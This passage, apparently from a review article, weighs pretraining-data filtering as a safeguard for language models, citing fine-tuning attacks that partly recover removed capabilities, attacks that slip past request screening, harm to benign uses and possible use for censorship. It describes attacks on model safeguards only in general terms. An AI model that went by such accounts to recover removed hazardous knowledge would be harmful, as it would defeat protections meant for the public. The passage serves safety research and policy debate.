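Creţu and colleagues quote other researchers who call filtering a "natural first step" and the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted capabilities. Supporters have good evidence, since filtering has outlasted other defences in several attacks on language models and makes accidental recovery of a capability less likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards, though the experiments are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results.

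Critics worry that people will infer a stronger promise than the evidence supports. When the University of Oxford (2025) announced O'Brien and colleagues' results, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". But the paper describes 300 million tokens of fine-tuning as not very much in absolute terms, and says that other attacks could probably recover more of the capability. A regulator who read only the announcement might conclude that the model could not learn the subject, when the experiment showed only that one kind of attack had not fully restored its knowledge.

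Filtering a closed model's training data leaves the model with less to reveal when an attack gets past request screening, and O'Brien and colleagues expect some attacks to get past any screen. Many developers combine safeguards for this reason, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence in depth. Some critics consider filtering redundant in closed models. They argue that a search tool can supply the missing text, so the developer has to screen requests anyway, and that filtering would add nothing if screening worked perfectly.

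The loss to ordinary users is harder to dismiss. Roland and colleagues point out that making vaccines and making biological weapons require overlapping knowledge. Image filters have made some models worse at drawing playgrounds and young mothers. General tests can miss such losses because few of their questions are affected. The case for filtering is therefore strongest where few people need the removed subject and the developer has another way to serve them.

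*Position* (2026) argues that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. A government could use the same filters to remove a massacre or an opposition party from a model's knowledge. Only well-resourced organisations could do this, because changing the data and training a new model takes far more money and expertise than adding instructions to a finished one, but the result would also be harder for users to undo. Users who get a refusal at least know that someone has restricted the subject, whereas a model trained on data that omits an event may just seem poorly informed, and users couldn't tell the difference unless the developer said what it had removed.
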